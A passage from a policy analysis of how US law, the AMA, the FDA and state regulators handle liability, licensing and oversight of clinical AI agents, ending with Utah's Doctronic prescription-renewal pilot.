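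Finally, suppose a physician had to approve the renewal and did so in four seconds without opening the record. A competent physician checks kidney function before renewing this drug, and the log would make her lapse easy to prove. The AMA's proposed protection shouldn't help her, because approving an order unread is not using the agent as intended. She might still shift part of the blame to the hospital if it gave her 300 renewals to approve in two hours. She would have had 24 seconds for each, and the hospital could not seriously have expected her to review them in that time.

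All three could have happened at once. Suppose a jury sets the damages at $2 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the developer, 35% to the hospital and 25% to the physician. The final cost to each depends on their relationships:

| Arrangement | Developer | Hospital | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $800,000 | $700,000 | $500,000 |
| The hospital employs the physician and covers her share | $800,000 | $1,200,000 | $0 |
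| The hospital has also agreed to indemnify the developer in full | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |

In the last row, the company most at fault pays nothing, which shows why the AMA objects to indemnification clauses. The example also assumes that everyone can pay. If the developer is a bankrupt start-up, the hospital has to cover the developer's $800,000 share in some states, while in others the patient goes without that money.

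### Is the AMA protecting patients or its members?

The obvious objection is that the AMA is shifting risk away from the physicians it represents. The AMA is fairly open about this interest, and its *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* gives physicians' concerns about liability as one reason for its AI policies since 2018. Other groups protect themselves too. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

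The proposal should be judged by its effects on patients, even though it comes from an interested party. Negligence law already protects a physician who uses a tool with reasonable care. A statute would also spare her the expense of a lawsuit and the risk of a wrong verdict. But depending on its wording, it might protect her from liability even when she used the agent as intended and still missed something a careful physician would have noticed, such as a patient's complaint about unusual bruising.

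The patient could then be left with nobody to sue successfully. The statute bars the claim against the physician, and the claim against the developer could fail if a court decides that the software isn't a product or accepts the argument that won in Alabama. The AMA's demand for mandatory insurance would not fix this, because a liability insurer pays only if the developer is liable. Legislatures should therefore establish the developer's liability before or when they remove the physician's.

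The AMA argues that liability should follow control. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a past president of the AMA, told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user is misguided. The economic case for this view is strong, because a developer that has to pay when its model misreads kidney tests will fix the model for every hospital, while a physician who has to pay can at best be more careful with her own patients. A physician who has 24 seconds for each renewal is an example of what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system she barely controls.

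Some developers agree that they should be liable. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system IDx-DR, welcomed the AMA's policy of holding developers accountable and described accepting liability as a distinguishing feature of autonomous AI. Accepting it is easier for this company because its product performs one narrow task, with an error rate the company has measured in a trial. The developer of an agent that handles hundreds of drugs would find its potential losses much harder to estimate, and its insurer might refuse to cover it. A refusal would suggest that the agent may not be ready.

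The principle also applies to physicians. In June the AMA's delegates called for AI tools to work at the direction of the treating physician. A physician who directs an agent has some control over it and should have matching liability. The AMA can't consistently ask for physicians to direct clinical AI without being responsible for how they use it. One consistent position is that physicians are liable for which patients they assign to the agent, the limits they set and the warnings they ignore, while developers are liable for the model's mistakes.

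To apply that rule, a court needs to know who controlled what. The hospital would have to record which version of the agent was running, what information it read, which alerts were active, and what the physician saw on her screen before she approved the order. Without those records, lawyers will tend to pursue the physician whose name is on the prescription.

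## Whether an AI system can be licensed to practice medicine

Unlike a lawsuit, licensing is meant to prevent harm. It tests competence, limits who may practice, and gives the state medical board someone to discipline. State legislatures wrote licensing laws with human applicants in mind, and all three functions work differently for software that a company owns, copies and updates.

### Testing competence

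A state board has to check separately that each applicant for a medical license has completed at least a year of residency and passed a three-step national exam. Software would take less work to examine, because one test on 10,000 cases would cover every identical copy.

Copies of the agent stay identical only until the developer updates the model or a hospital connects it to a different record system. A license would therefore have to name the version and the setup, and lapse when either changed materially.

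An AI system's license would also have to be narrow. A physician's license can cover all of medicine because she is expected to know her limits, but a language model may attempt a task that nobody has tested it on. States already issue narrower licenses to dentists, podiatrists and optometrists, who may treat only certain parts of the body. A license for the blood-thinner agent might cover a few drugs and exclude patients with recent bleeding.

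### Limiting who may practice

Practicing medicine without a license is a crime, and state definitions of practice are broad enough to include diagnosing disease and prescribing drugs. If the agent picks a dose itself, a prosecutor can't charge the software but could accuse the company that runs it. The company would reply that a licensed physician is treating the patient and the agent is only a tool. That is a good defense as long as the physician reads the agent's orders.

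A company that develops an AI system usually can't get a medical license of its own. Many states prohibit corporations from practicing medicine or employing physicians to do so, with exceptions for hospitals and some others. The aim is to keep owners' financial interests out of clinical decisions. Licensing a company's software would come close to licensing the company, because the company decides how to train the model and when to change it.

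At the same June 2026 meeting that dealt with AI, the AMA strengthened its opposition to corporate medicine. The new policy calls for actively practicing physicians to own a majority of any medical practice and keep final authority over clinical decisions. According to the American Medical Association's annotated committee report, the committee wanted more study, but the House adopted the resolution. Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* reports that the AMA considers the policy some of its "most specific" guidance on the subject. The delegates aimed it at private equity firms and management companies, but a developer whose agent prescribes for a clinic's patients would also be an unlicensed company with a large say in their treatment.

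### Discipline

A dangerous AI agent is in one respect easier to remove from practice than a dangerous physician. A developer can switch off every copy of an agent at once, while some physicians who lost their license in one state have kept practicing in another.

Suspending an AI agent's license could disrupt far more care than suspending a physician's. When a board suspends one family physician, perhaps 2,000 patients have to find another. An agent that handles 200 orders a month at each of 500 hospitals handles 100,000 a month in total, and a board would hesitate to suspend it unless the hospitals could do that work themselves.

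Discipline is also meant to deter, but software has no career to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on the developer. Otherwise the developer could retrain the model slightly, rename it and apply again. Pharmacy regulation is a better template than physician licensing. A pharmacy holds a state permit and must name a pharmacist in charge, who answers to the board personally. A permit for an agent could likewise name a responsible physician at the hospital or the developer.

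### Proposals to license AI

In 2024 David Blumenthal, a former national coordinator for health information technology, and Bakul Patel, a former head of digital health at the FDA who had moved to Google, proposed regulating generative AI in medicine more like a clinician than a device. Their article in *NEJM AI* describes specified training, exams, a period of use under physicians' supervision, and later retesting. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol outlined a similar pathway in *The Lancet* in 2025, in which an AI system would gain autonomy in stages, as residents do. Later that year Eric Bressman and colleagues argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* for licensing each system with a defined scope of practice.

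The supervised period is the most useful part of these proposals, because it would reveal problems that an exam misses. Suppose ten hospitals each ran the blood-thinner agent for six months at 200 orders a month, with a physician approving every order. If none of the 12,000 orders was harmful, the board could rule out a harm rate above about 1 in 4,000 under the same conditions. The board would have to count dangerous orders as harmful even if a physician corrected them, since nobody would correct them once supervision ended.

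It is less clear who should examine AI systems. State boards regulate medical practice but have little experience testing software, and a developer would face a separate review in every state. The FDA has more technical expertise but doesn't regulate medical practice. Congress could create a national licensing body, but that would transfer to the federal government a power the states have held for more than a century.

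Federal law lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would expand that phrase to include AI, provided that the FDA had authorized the product and a state statute allowed it to prescribe the drug in question. The bill creates no renewal process and no board to hear complaints. To stop a dangerous agent, the FDA would have to withdraw its authorization or the state would have to change its law. The bill would not change the separate federal statute that governs opioids and other controlled drugs.

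The bill would therefore allow nothing in a state that had not acted. The Cicero Institute wrote a model bill for an autonomous AI provider to get states to act. Utah has let AI renew prescriptions without a medical license, under an agreement with the company. A bill introduced in North Carolina's senate in 2025 is closer to ordinary licensing. It would require chatbots that deal with health information to have a state license, and applicants to submit evidence from controlled trials.

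The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 guidance instead treats AI as a tool and holds the physician responsible for how she uses it and for being able to explain why she followed or rejected its advice. Nobody examines the AI, and a board can regulate its use only through the physician's license. The Federation also co-owns the national licensing exam and drafts model policies for the boards. If the states ever wanted an exam for AI, the Federation would be an obvious choice to help write it, which may be why Tyroch wanted a law to stop the Federation from doing so.

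### What became of the AMA resolution

Tyroch's proposal reached the House of Delegates in June 2026 as Resolution 246, one of three on the subject. Resolution 238 used the same words as the Texas Medical Association's policy against independent AI. The third, Resolution 249, asked for AI prescribers to be "regulated and licensed by an appropriate body", so some of the AMA's own delegates were proposing to license AI. The committee that heard testimony on the resolutions combined them, and the House then rewrote the result:

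| Text | AI that diagnoses or prescribes | Licenses for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 238 | Prohibit it as an independent tool | Not mentioned |
| Resolution 246 (Tyroch) | Prohibit it as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care | Prohibit the Federation from enabling independent ones |
| Resolution 249 | Allow it under direct physician supervision | Require one |
| Committee's version | Prohibit it as an independent tool | Study the issue |
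| Version the House adopted | Allow it at the treating physician's direction, on further conditions | Study the issue |

The committee reported substantial support for a ban, but the House replaced the ban with conditions for "autonomous or semiautonomous" AI. The adopted text still has the title "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence".

One condition is that such tools follow the AMA's policy on "Augmented Intelligence in Health Care", which is the title of the 2018 and 2019 policies. The requirement for a qualified human in clinical decisions is in the 2024 policy, which has a different title. The delegates probably meant all three policies, but a developer could argue that the condition doesn't include the 2024 one.

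The debate explains some of the compromise. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), which reposts a MedPage Today report, recounts a story from Avani Patel, a Mississippi physician. An AI program had read a patient's result of 11.2 as HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes. The number was the patient's hemoglobin, for which 11.2 suggests mild anemia at most. Patel wanted clear policy immediately, with further study at the same time. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, wanted to study the issue before adopting any policy. She also objected that renewing drugs for diabetes, depression or blood clots is not merely an administrative task.

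### The November 2026 policy

At its November 2026 meeting, the AMA ruled out licensing AI as a physician. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* says the new policy clarifies the boundaries around the technology. Its press release, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*, describes a "clear line" between AI as a tool to support health care and the practice of medicine.

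Ruling out a physician's license for AI excludes very little, because none of the proposals above would let software practice the whole of medicine. It could still allow Resolution 249's license from "an appropriate body" or a permit modeled on a pharmacy's. The statement in the press release excludes much more. If AI is always a tool and never practices medicine, no state should let an agent prescribe on its own, whatever the state calls the permission.

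The narrower boundary fits the October framework easily because clinical authority can be limited to one task, while a physician's license also lets her open a practice and supervise others. Some health care workers already have authority for a task without a license. In most states, a medical assistant can give a vaccine without a license because a physician has delegated the task to her and remains responsible for it.

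The comparison with medical assistants is limited because states generally don't let physicians delegate medical judgment to unlicensed staff. An assistant may inject a vaccine but may not decide which blood thinner a patient needs. The blood-thinner agent makes that kind of decision. Calling it a tool avoids the problem as long as a physician makes the final choice. Once she stops reviewing individual orders, a state would have to broaden its delegation rules or create a limited license for the agent. The AMA's delegates have opposed the most independent form of licensure and have not endorsed broader delegation rules.

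The framework's four questions remain useful even if AI systems are never licensed as physicians, because legislatures still have to decide which tasks to reserve for license holders. The November policy also supports interpreting an AI system's clinical authority as permission to work under the direction of a physician, who can withdraw that permission.

### State laws on titles and practice

Some states already have laws against presenting AI as a clinician. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developers and deployers from using terms that imply a licensed person is providing the care, and the state's licensing boards can enforce it. Oregon bars nonhuman entities, explicitly including AI agents, from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse".

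Title laws protect patients from deception, since someone who thinks a nurse is answering may trust the advice more and see no need to ask anyone else. But they regulate only what companies call their software. The blood-thinner agent could order the wrong dose without breaking either law, as long as nobody called it a doctor or a nurse.

Illinois went further in August 2025 by restricting what AI may do in psychotherapy. Licensed therapists there may use it for administrative work and some other support. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, or produce treatment plans without a licensed professional's review and approval. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. A 2025 Nevada law also restricts AI in mental health care and prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide such care professionally.

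The Illinois approach is simple to enforce because it depends on the task and not on how well the software performs. Ignoring performance is also a weakness, because a system that treated mild anxiety as well as a therapist in a trial would still be illegal until the legislature changed the law. The AMA's framework would at least give the developer a way to present that evidence.

Congress could also override state laws. Tyroch listed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws among her reasons for acting. The US House passed it in 2025, but the Senate removed it.

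### Income, access and patient safety

Economists have long suspected that licensing protects physicians as well as patients. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that it let physicians limit their numbers and so raise their incomes. On this view, the AMA opposes independent AI to protect physicians' incomes from cheaper competition, as any profession would.

The best evidence comes from studies of nurse practitioners, nurses with graduate training whom some states allow to treat patients and prescribe without a physician's supervision. In 2016 Morris Kleiner and colleagues found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners' prescribing raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3% to 16%. The limits were associated with higher pay for physicians and lower pay for nurse practitioners. They found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums, though both are crude measures of quality.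 More direct evidence on safety comes from a 2000 trial in which Mary Mundinger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients to a nurse practitioner or a physician for primary care. The two groups were about equally healthy six months later.

The AMA replies that wider scopes of practice endanger patients, and it promotes a finding that nurse practitioners' care is linked to 11% longer stays in emergency departments. David Chan and Yiqun Chen reported the same figure in a 2022 study of emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, along with 20% more preventable hospitalizations. This is good evidence that training matters for complicated patients. But the study also found that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would do better than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time, so a license is a rough guide to the quality of an individual's care.

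These studies show that the AMA's safety argument can be right in an emergency department but much weaker for routine checkups. The same is probably true of agents, but none of the studies involved AI, so they can't show whether an agent would be safe without a physician.

Access is the harder problem for the AMA. More than 70 million Americans live in areas that the federal government classifies as short of primary care clinicians. If every agent needs the direction of a treating physician, agents can't do much for patients who have no physician. At the June debate Leanna Knight, a delegate for residents and fellows, raised the opposite worry, that vulnerable patients would get "algorithmic care" while others saw a doctor. That could well happen, but whether it would harm vulnerable patients depends on what care they get now. An agent that renews prescriptions may be worse than a good physician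 but still much better than no care for a patient who would otherwise run out of blood pressure pills.

The AMA's payment policy adds to the suspicion. Since 2019, the AMA has wanted insurers to pay for AI only when the AI complies with state practice and licensure laws. If an agent needed a license to work alone and no state would grant one, insurers following this policy would pay for AI mainly through physicians' practices.

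State medical boards have to be careful about conflicts of interest when they regulate AI systems that could compete with physicians, because physicians usually hold most of the seats. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The court held that because practicing dentists controlled the board, it was immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervised it. A medical board that ordered an AI company out of the market without such supervision could face a similar antitrust case.

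The AMA's financial interest doesn't make its safety argument wrong, and the misread hemoglobin result is the kind of error a physician should catch. But a safety rule should change when the evidence changes, and the October framework allows for this better than the November policy. The AMA could answer much of the criticism by stating what results would persuade it to let an agent renew a low-risk drug for patients who have no physician.

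## Federal device regulation and guidance from other health bodies

The FDA can already do part of what the AMA's framework asks, because it can demand evidence about a product before it reaches patients. Its power covers only medical devices, so the developer of the blood-thinner agent must first determine whether the agent is a medical device.

### When clinical software is a medical device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that the FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing. The FDA therefore usually does not review prior authorization agents, even though their mistakes can delay treatment.

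In 2016 Congress also exempted some decision support software. The FDA's current reading of that exemption is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it revised in January. The law firm memo Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption has four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
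2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional's decision or makes recommendations to her.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

If the blood-thinner software only suggests a dose to a physician based on the patient's kidney results, and shows her the guideline behind it, it probably meets all four criteria, and the developer can sell it without asking the FDA. If the software places the order itself, it fails the third criterion because it replaces the physician's decision instead of supporting it. Software that advises patients also fails, since patients are not health care professionals. The CITI Program, which runs training courses on research rules, calls such software "generally device territory".

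An agent that prepares an order and waits for a physician to approve it is harder to classify. Its developer can argue that the order is only a recommendation until the physician approves it. The fourth criterion concerns how the developer intends the physician to use the software, and a physician who approves an order in four seconds may be relying on it in a way the developer never officially intended. The FDA could answer that software built for four-second approvals was never intended for independent review. Even so, the exemption gives developers a reason to keep an approval step that does little for safety.

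The January revision loosened the rules slightly. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the FDA will no longer enforce device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if it meets the other criteria. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises still expecting oversight of software that issues time-critical directives or doesn't show its reasoning. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made them without seeking public comment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation. That seems right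 for agents, because the new leniency applies to recommendations and not to actions.

### Why language models strain the rules

The FDA typically regulates a product according to its intended use, as AgencyIQ's *What does the advent of generative AI mean for the FDA* explains. This works well for the eye-screening system IDx-DR, which can only look for diabetic eye disease. But a general-purpose language model can discuss almost any illness, and its developer can say that nobody should use it for diagnosis. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview, although in one study nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health.

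When a company builds a prescribing agent on such a model, the FDA expects that company to evaluate the finished agent. But the underlying model keeps its other abilities. A patient who texts the blood-thinner agent about a missed pill might also mention chest pain, and the model could start giving advice that nobody has tested.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, addressed this problem. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, describes several of its ideas. Directive advice would count as just as directive even if the device also told patients to talk to their doctor. Reviewers would assess realistic conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and drift into telling the patient what to do. They would also test whether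 a device stays within its scope when users try to push it beyond that scope, and would count refusing too often as a failure.

Agents that coordinate other software are even harder to regulate. The review *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (2026) argues that current rules center on individual devices and that these agents need new forms of oversight. For example, a hospital's agent could use an authorized kidney calculator and an authorized heart monitor but combine their results badly.

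The FDA has also traditionally authorized a fixed version of a device. The manufacturer tests it on representative inputs and must return to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A language model can answer the same request differently on different days, and it accepts more kinds of input than anyone can test. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the discussion paper as acknowledging that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input".

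The company selling the agent often rents the model from another company. The seller can ask for a particular version, but only while the supplier keeps it running.

### Pre-approved plans for later changes

The FDA's main tool for updates is the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how each will be tested, and what results count as a pass, and it assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later release any change it covers without a new submission, as long as the new version passes. A new intended use would still need a separate review. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the first of these plans emerged as early as 2020, several years before Congress formally authorized them.

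For the blood-thinner agent, a plan might let the developer replace the language model if the new version handles 3,000 simulated patients without a dangerous order. It might also require the developer to run the new version silently at three hospitals for a period and to have a way to restore the old version within an hour. The plan would not cover extending the agent to patients under 18.

The pass mark should account for developers trying many versions, since an unsafe one could pass by chance. Suppose a version makes a dangerous order in 1 of every 1,000 cases. Its chance of completing 3,000 independent cases without one is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require any version that passes to pass again on new cases.

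When an agent runs on a rented model, its developer can't describe in advance the changes that another company will make to the model. The discussion paper asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. It also suggests that a model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model in a "master file" that manufacturers could refer to. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) covers the paper, including this proposal. The file would not authorize the model for any use, and the FDA recognizes that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A contract that guarantees notice of every update could be more useful than the file to manufacturers with enough bargaining power to get one.

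### What the FDA is considering

The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA says it proposes no change in policy. Covington points out that key guidance took years to arrive after the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI.

The paper rates each function of a product on how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and on the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Advising hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on both scales. Advising a patient how to adjust insulin ranks high even though the software only gives information. Among actions the software takes by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The blood-thinner agent would be near the top of both scales.

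These scales fit the AMA's questions about which tasks agents may perform and in which situations. They also reveal a gap in the exemption for decision support, which depends much more on whether a clinician makes the decision than on how badly a patient could be hurt. The FDA has not said which functions on its two scales are devices. According to Covington, the agency acknowledges that some agents may fall outside device regulation.

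For products it does review, the FDA suggests an approach similar to how medicine evaluates physicians. The finished product would first be tested on tasks such as calculating a dose for a patient with poor kidney function. Agents would also have to detect when a tool fails and stop for a person before an irreversible action. Manufacturers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, ranging from tests on past records to a study with patients, though not every product would need such a study. One possible standard is the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

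Its most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly favors this, arguing that a study before release covers only one version and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has a financial interest because device developers are its clients, but its point about versions is sound.

The danger is that software spreads quickly. A developer needs 300 cases without harm to rule out a harm rate above 1%, and 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. If an agent tested on only 300 cases then handles 100,000 orders a month, it could injure up to 1,000 patients in the first month, and that would still be consistent with the evidence. If the FDA capped that month at 2,000 orders, the maximum would be 20. Monitoring can reasonably replace some early evidence only if the agent's use grows slowly enough for someone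 to notice the harm.

### The AMA's proposals to the FDA

The AMA sent its own proposals in October. In its summary, it calls for "risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible medical device innovation". That is compatible with the FDA's two scales, but many groups that disagree about particular products could endorse it. The AMA's earlier policies better indicate where it would draw the lines.

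The 2024 House policy ties scrutiny to potential harm, so agents that prescribe or diagnose without a physician's approval should undergo review before release. Almost any version of the blood-thinner agent would need this review. The FDA could also make the disclosures in that policy a condition of authorization.

If oversight is proportional to risk, software that books appointments or drafts notes for a physician to check should receive little or none. Exempting an agent merely because a physician nominally approves its orders would be harder to reconcile with the AMA's policies.

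The AMA recommended in 2024 that the FDA require ongoing validation of AI tools, according to MedTech Dive. Under such a requirement, a developer would have to keep showing that its agent works after the model is updated or the patient population changes.

These positions support both halves of the framework's principle, which calls for evidence first and good performance afterward. However, FDA authorization would not be enough to earn an agent clinical authority. The FDA would judge whether the agent is safe and effective for its intended use, while a hospital would need to know whether the agent works with the hospital's own laboratory system and staff. If the FDA exempts a product that performs a clinical function, the framework still requires evidence, so the hospital would have to get it from the developer without the agency's help.

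The AMA was one of many groups to comment, and RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports competing views on the FDA's approach. Provider groups told the agency that developers, not doctors, should be accountable for these devices, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks the FDA not to apply them to software that is not legally a device. In comments on an earlier FDA request that 24x7 describes, the American Hospital Association wanted monitoring to focus on higher-risk devices and the agency to address the barriers hospitals face in monitoring them.

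### Federal programs and the products authorized so far

The federal government is also helping clinical AI reach patients sooner. The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts selected companies from the usual requirement for authorization before release while they collect data from real patients. The pilot is linked to ACCESS, a Medicare experiment that bases payment for technology-supported care of chronic conditions on patients' results. One TEMPO participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone.

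TEMPO at least partly reverses the order the AMA wants. In a separate article on Limbic, Innolitics says the public record does not show exactly what evidence the FDA reviewed before accepting the company, though a study in *Nature Medicine* gives some idea. If that evidence was strong and the pilot stops products that do badly, TEMPO could serve as the supervised period that several licensing proposals recommend. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing the entry standard and the results that would end a company's participation.

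The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which funds ambitious medical research, goes further toward autonomy. In January 2026 it announced ADVOCATE, a program to develop an AI agent that helps manage patients' cardiovascular disease and to obtain FDA authorization for it. The program also includes a second AI agent to supervise the first. Another agency, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, launched a two-part Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative on October 7, according to a news item carried by ASHE's *FDA seeks feedback on potential regulatory approaches for generative AI-enabled medical devices*. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

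Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the FDA has broadened its exemption for wellness products but has not loosened its regulation of AI devices. Many companies are staying with administrative tools until the agency clarifies its requirements, she said, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorized any agent based on a language model. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics says that the agency cleared a language model function from UpDoc on December 23, 2025, and gives the clearance number. UpDoc makes agentic AI that follows up with patients between visits.

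The two accounts may differ over what counts as a generative AI device. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. In such a design, the language model talks to the patient but does not devise the treatment, so the department may not have counted the product. On either account, the FDA has not authorized a language model to diagnose patients or choose their drugs by its own judgment.

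Some other products are at earlier stages. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to a few generative AI tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports. Companies with this status get faster and closer contact with the agency during development, but they still need authorization to sell their devices.

### Guidance from other health bodies

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group of health systems and technology companies. The voluntary guidance recommends that health care organizations set up governance, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, check tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality, report safety problems confidentially and train staff.

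The guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition is useful because it gives hospitals steps they can take immediately. However, an agent could pass through the whole process without anyone deciding whether it should be allowed to prescribe, which is where the AMA's questions start. The guidance also makes hospitals responsible for much of the monitoring, and Robert Califf, when he was FDA commissioner, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in use.

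The AMA's own earlier advice to hospitals has a similar gap. Its toolkit, built with Manatt, takes them through eight steps, from executive accountability to readiness for new tools. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*, a hospital's AI policy should list permitted uses, such as drafting marketing materials, and prohibited uses, such as entering patients' information into public AI tools. This list is a natural place to specify what an agent may do, but a hospital would have to add its own categories for prescribing and monitoring.

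The World Health Organization issued nonbinding guidance on large general-purpose models in 2024, with recommendations for governments, developers and health care providers. It recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve such models for health care, and that they require independent audits after release when the models are used on a large scale. The WHO is more willing than the AMA to make government responsible, and it worries more about countries whose patients are missing from the training data. It says less about when an individual agent may stop asking a physician for approval.

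Device regulators from several countries, including the FDA, coordinate through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. In January 2025 the Forum published ten principles for developing devices that use machine learning. It recommends test data independent of the training data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after release. It also recommends that developers consider how people and the AI perform together, which the studies of physicians working with AI suggest is essential. The principles are not directly binding, but manufacturers that ignore them may struggle to satisfy the regulators that helped write them.

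| Guidance | Intended readers | Permitted tasks and situations | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA framework | Mainly policymakers and health care organizations | Asks which tasks an agent may do, and when | Asks who answers for the agent's actions |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Health care organizations | Leaves the choice to each organization | Assigns oversight within the organization |
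| World Health Organization | Governments, developers and providers | Wants a regulator to assess models for health care | Wants governments to set rules, including on liability |
| International Medical Device Regulators Forum | Device manufacturers and regulators | Ties testing to the intended use | Concentrates on the manufacturer's duties |

The Joint Commission could do the most to make hospitals address the AMA's questions. Many hospitals use its accreditation to show that they meet the conditions for Medicare payment, so they would find it hard to ignore a standard that required evidence for each clinical function an agent performs. That standard would not apply to an online company that renews prescriptions but does not run a hospital.

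## The four questions applied to prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic is one such online company. Its AI agent interviews patients who need a prescription renewed and decides whether to renew it. Utah launched a trial of the agent in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The company and the state signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

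### How the agent renews a prescription

According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), a patient confirms that she is in Utah, names the drug and chooses a Utah pharmacy. She then uploads her ID and a selfie and pays $4. Under the agreement, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her information, and how to complain to the state.

The patient has to submit a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If they don't match, it refers her to technical support, not to a physician. If they match, it looks her up in Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

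The agent then asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, and what else she takes. It also asks about side effects, allergies and recent illnesses, and whether she has had the recommended laboratory tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the agent sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days straight to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. A physician takes over if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the drug may be causing problems. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The agent can't start a new drug or change a dose.

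Most of the clinical information therefore comes from the patient. Suppose she takes the blood thinner apixaban for atrial fibrillation. The US label recommends a lower dose if at least two of these are true: she is 80 or older, she weighs 60 kg or less, or her creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) is 1.5 mg/dL or more. She knows her age and weight, but few people know their creatinine. The agreement has the agent ask whether she has had her tests, but doesn't require it to see the results.

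In May 2026 the Office examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the benefits of access with the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair if the clinician is a telehealth physician who has never met the patient, but the patient's own physician's office would normally have her test results.

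### The 192 drugs

The agreement lists 192 drugs the agent may renew. Many are ordinary treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and high cholesterol, and some are vitamins or painkillers available without a prescription. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says the program excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and certain other categories.

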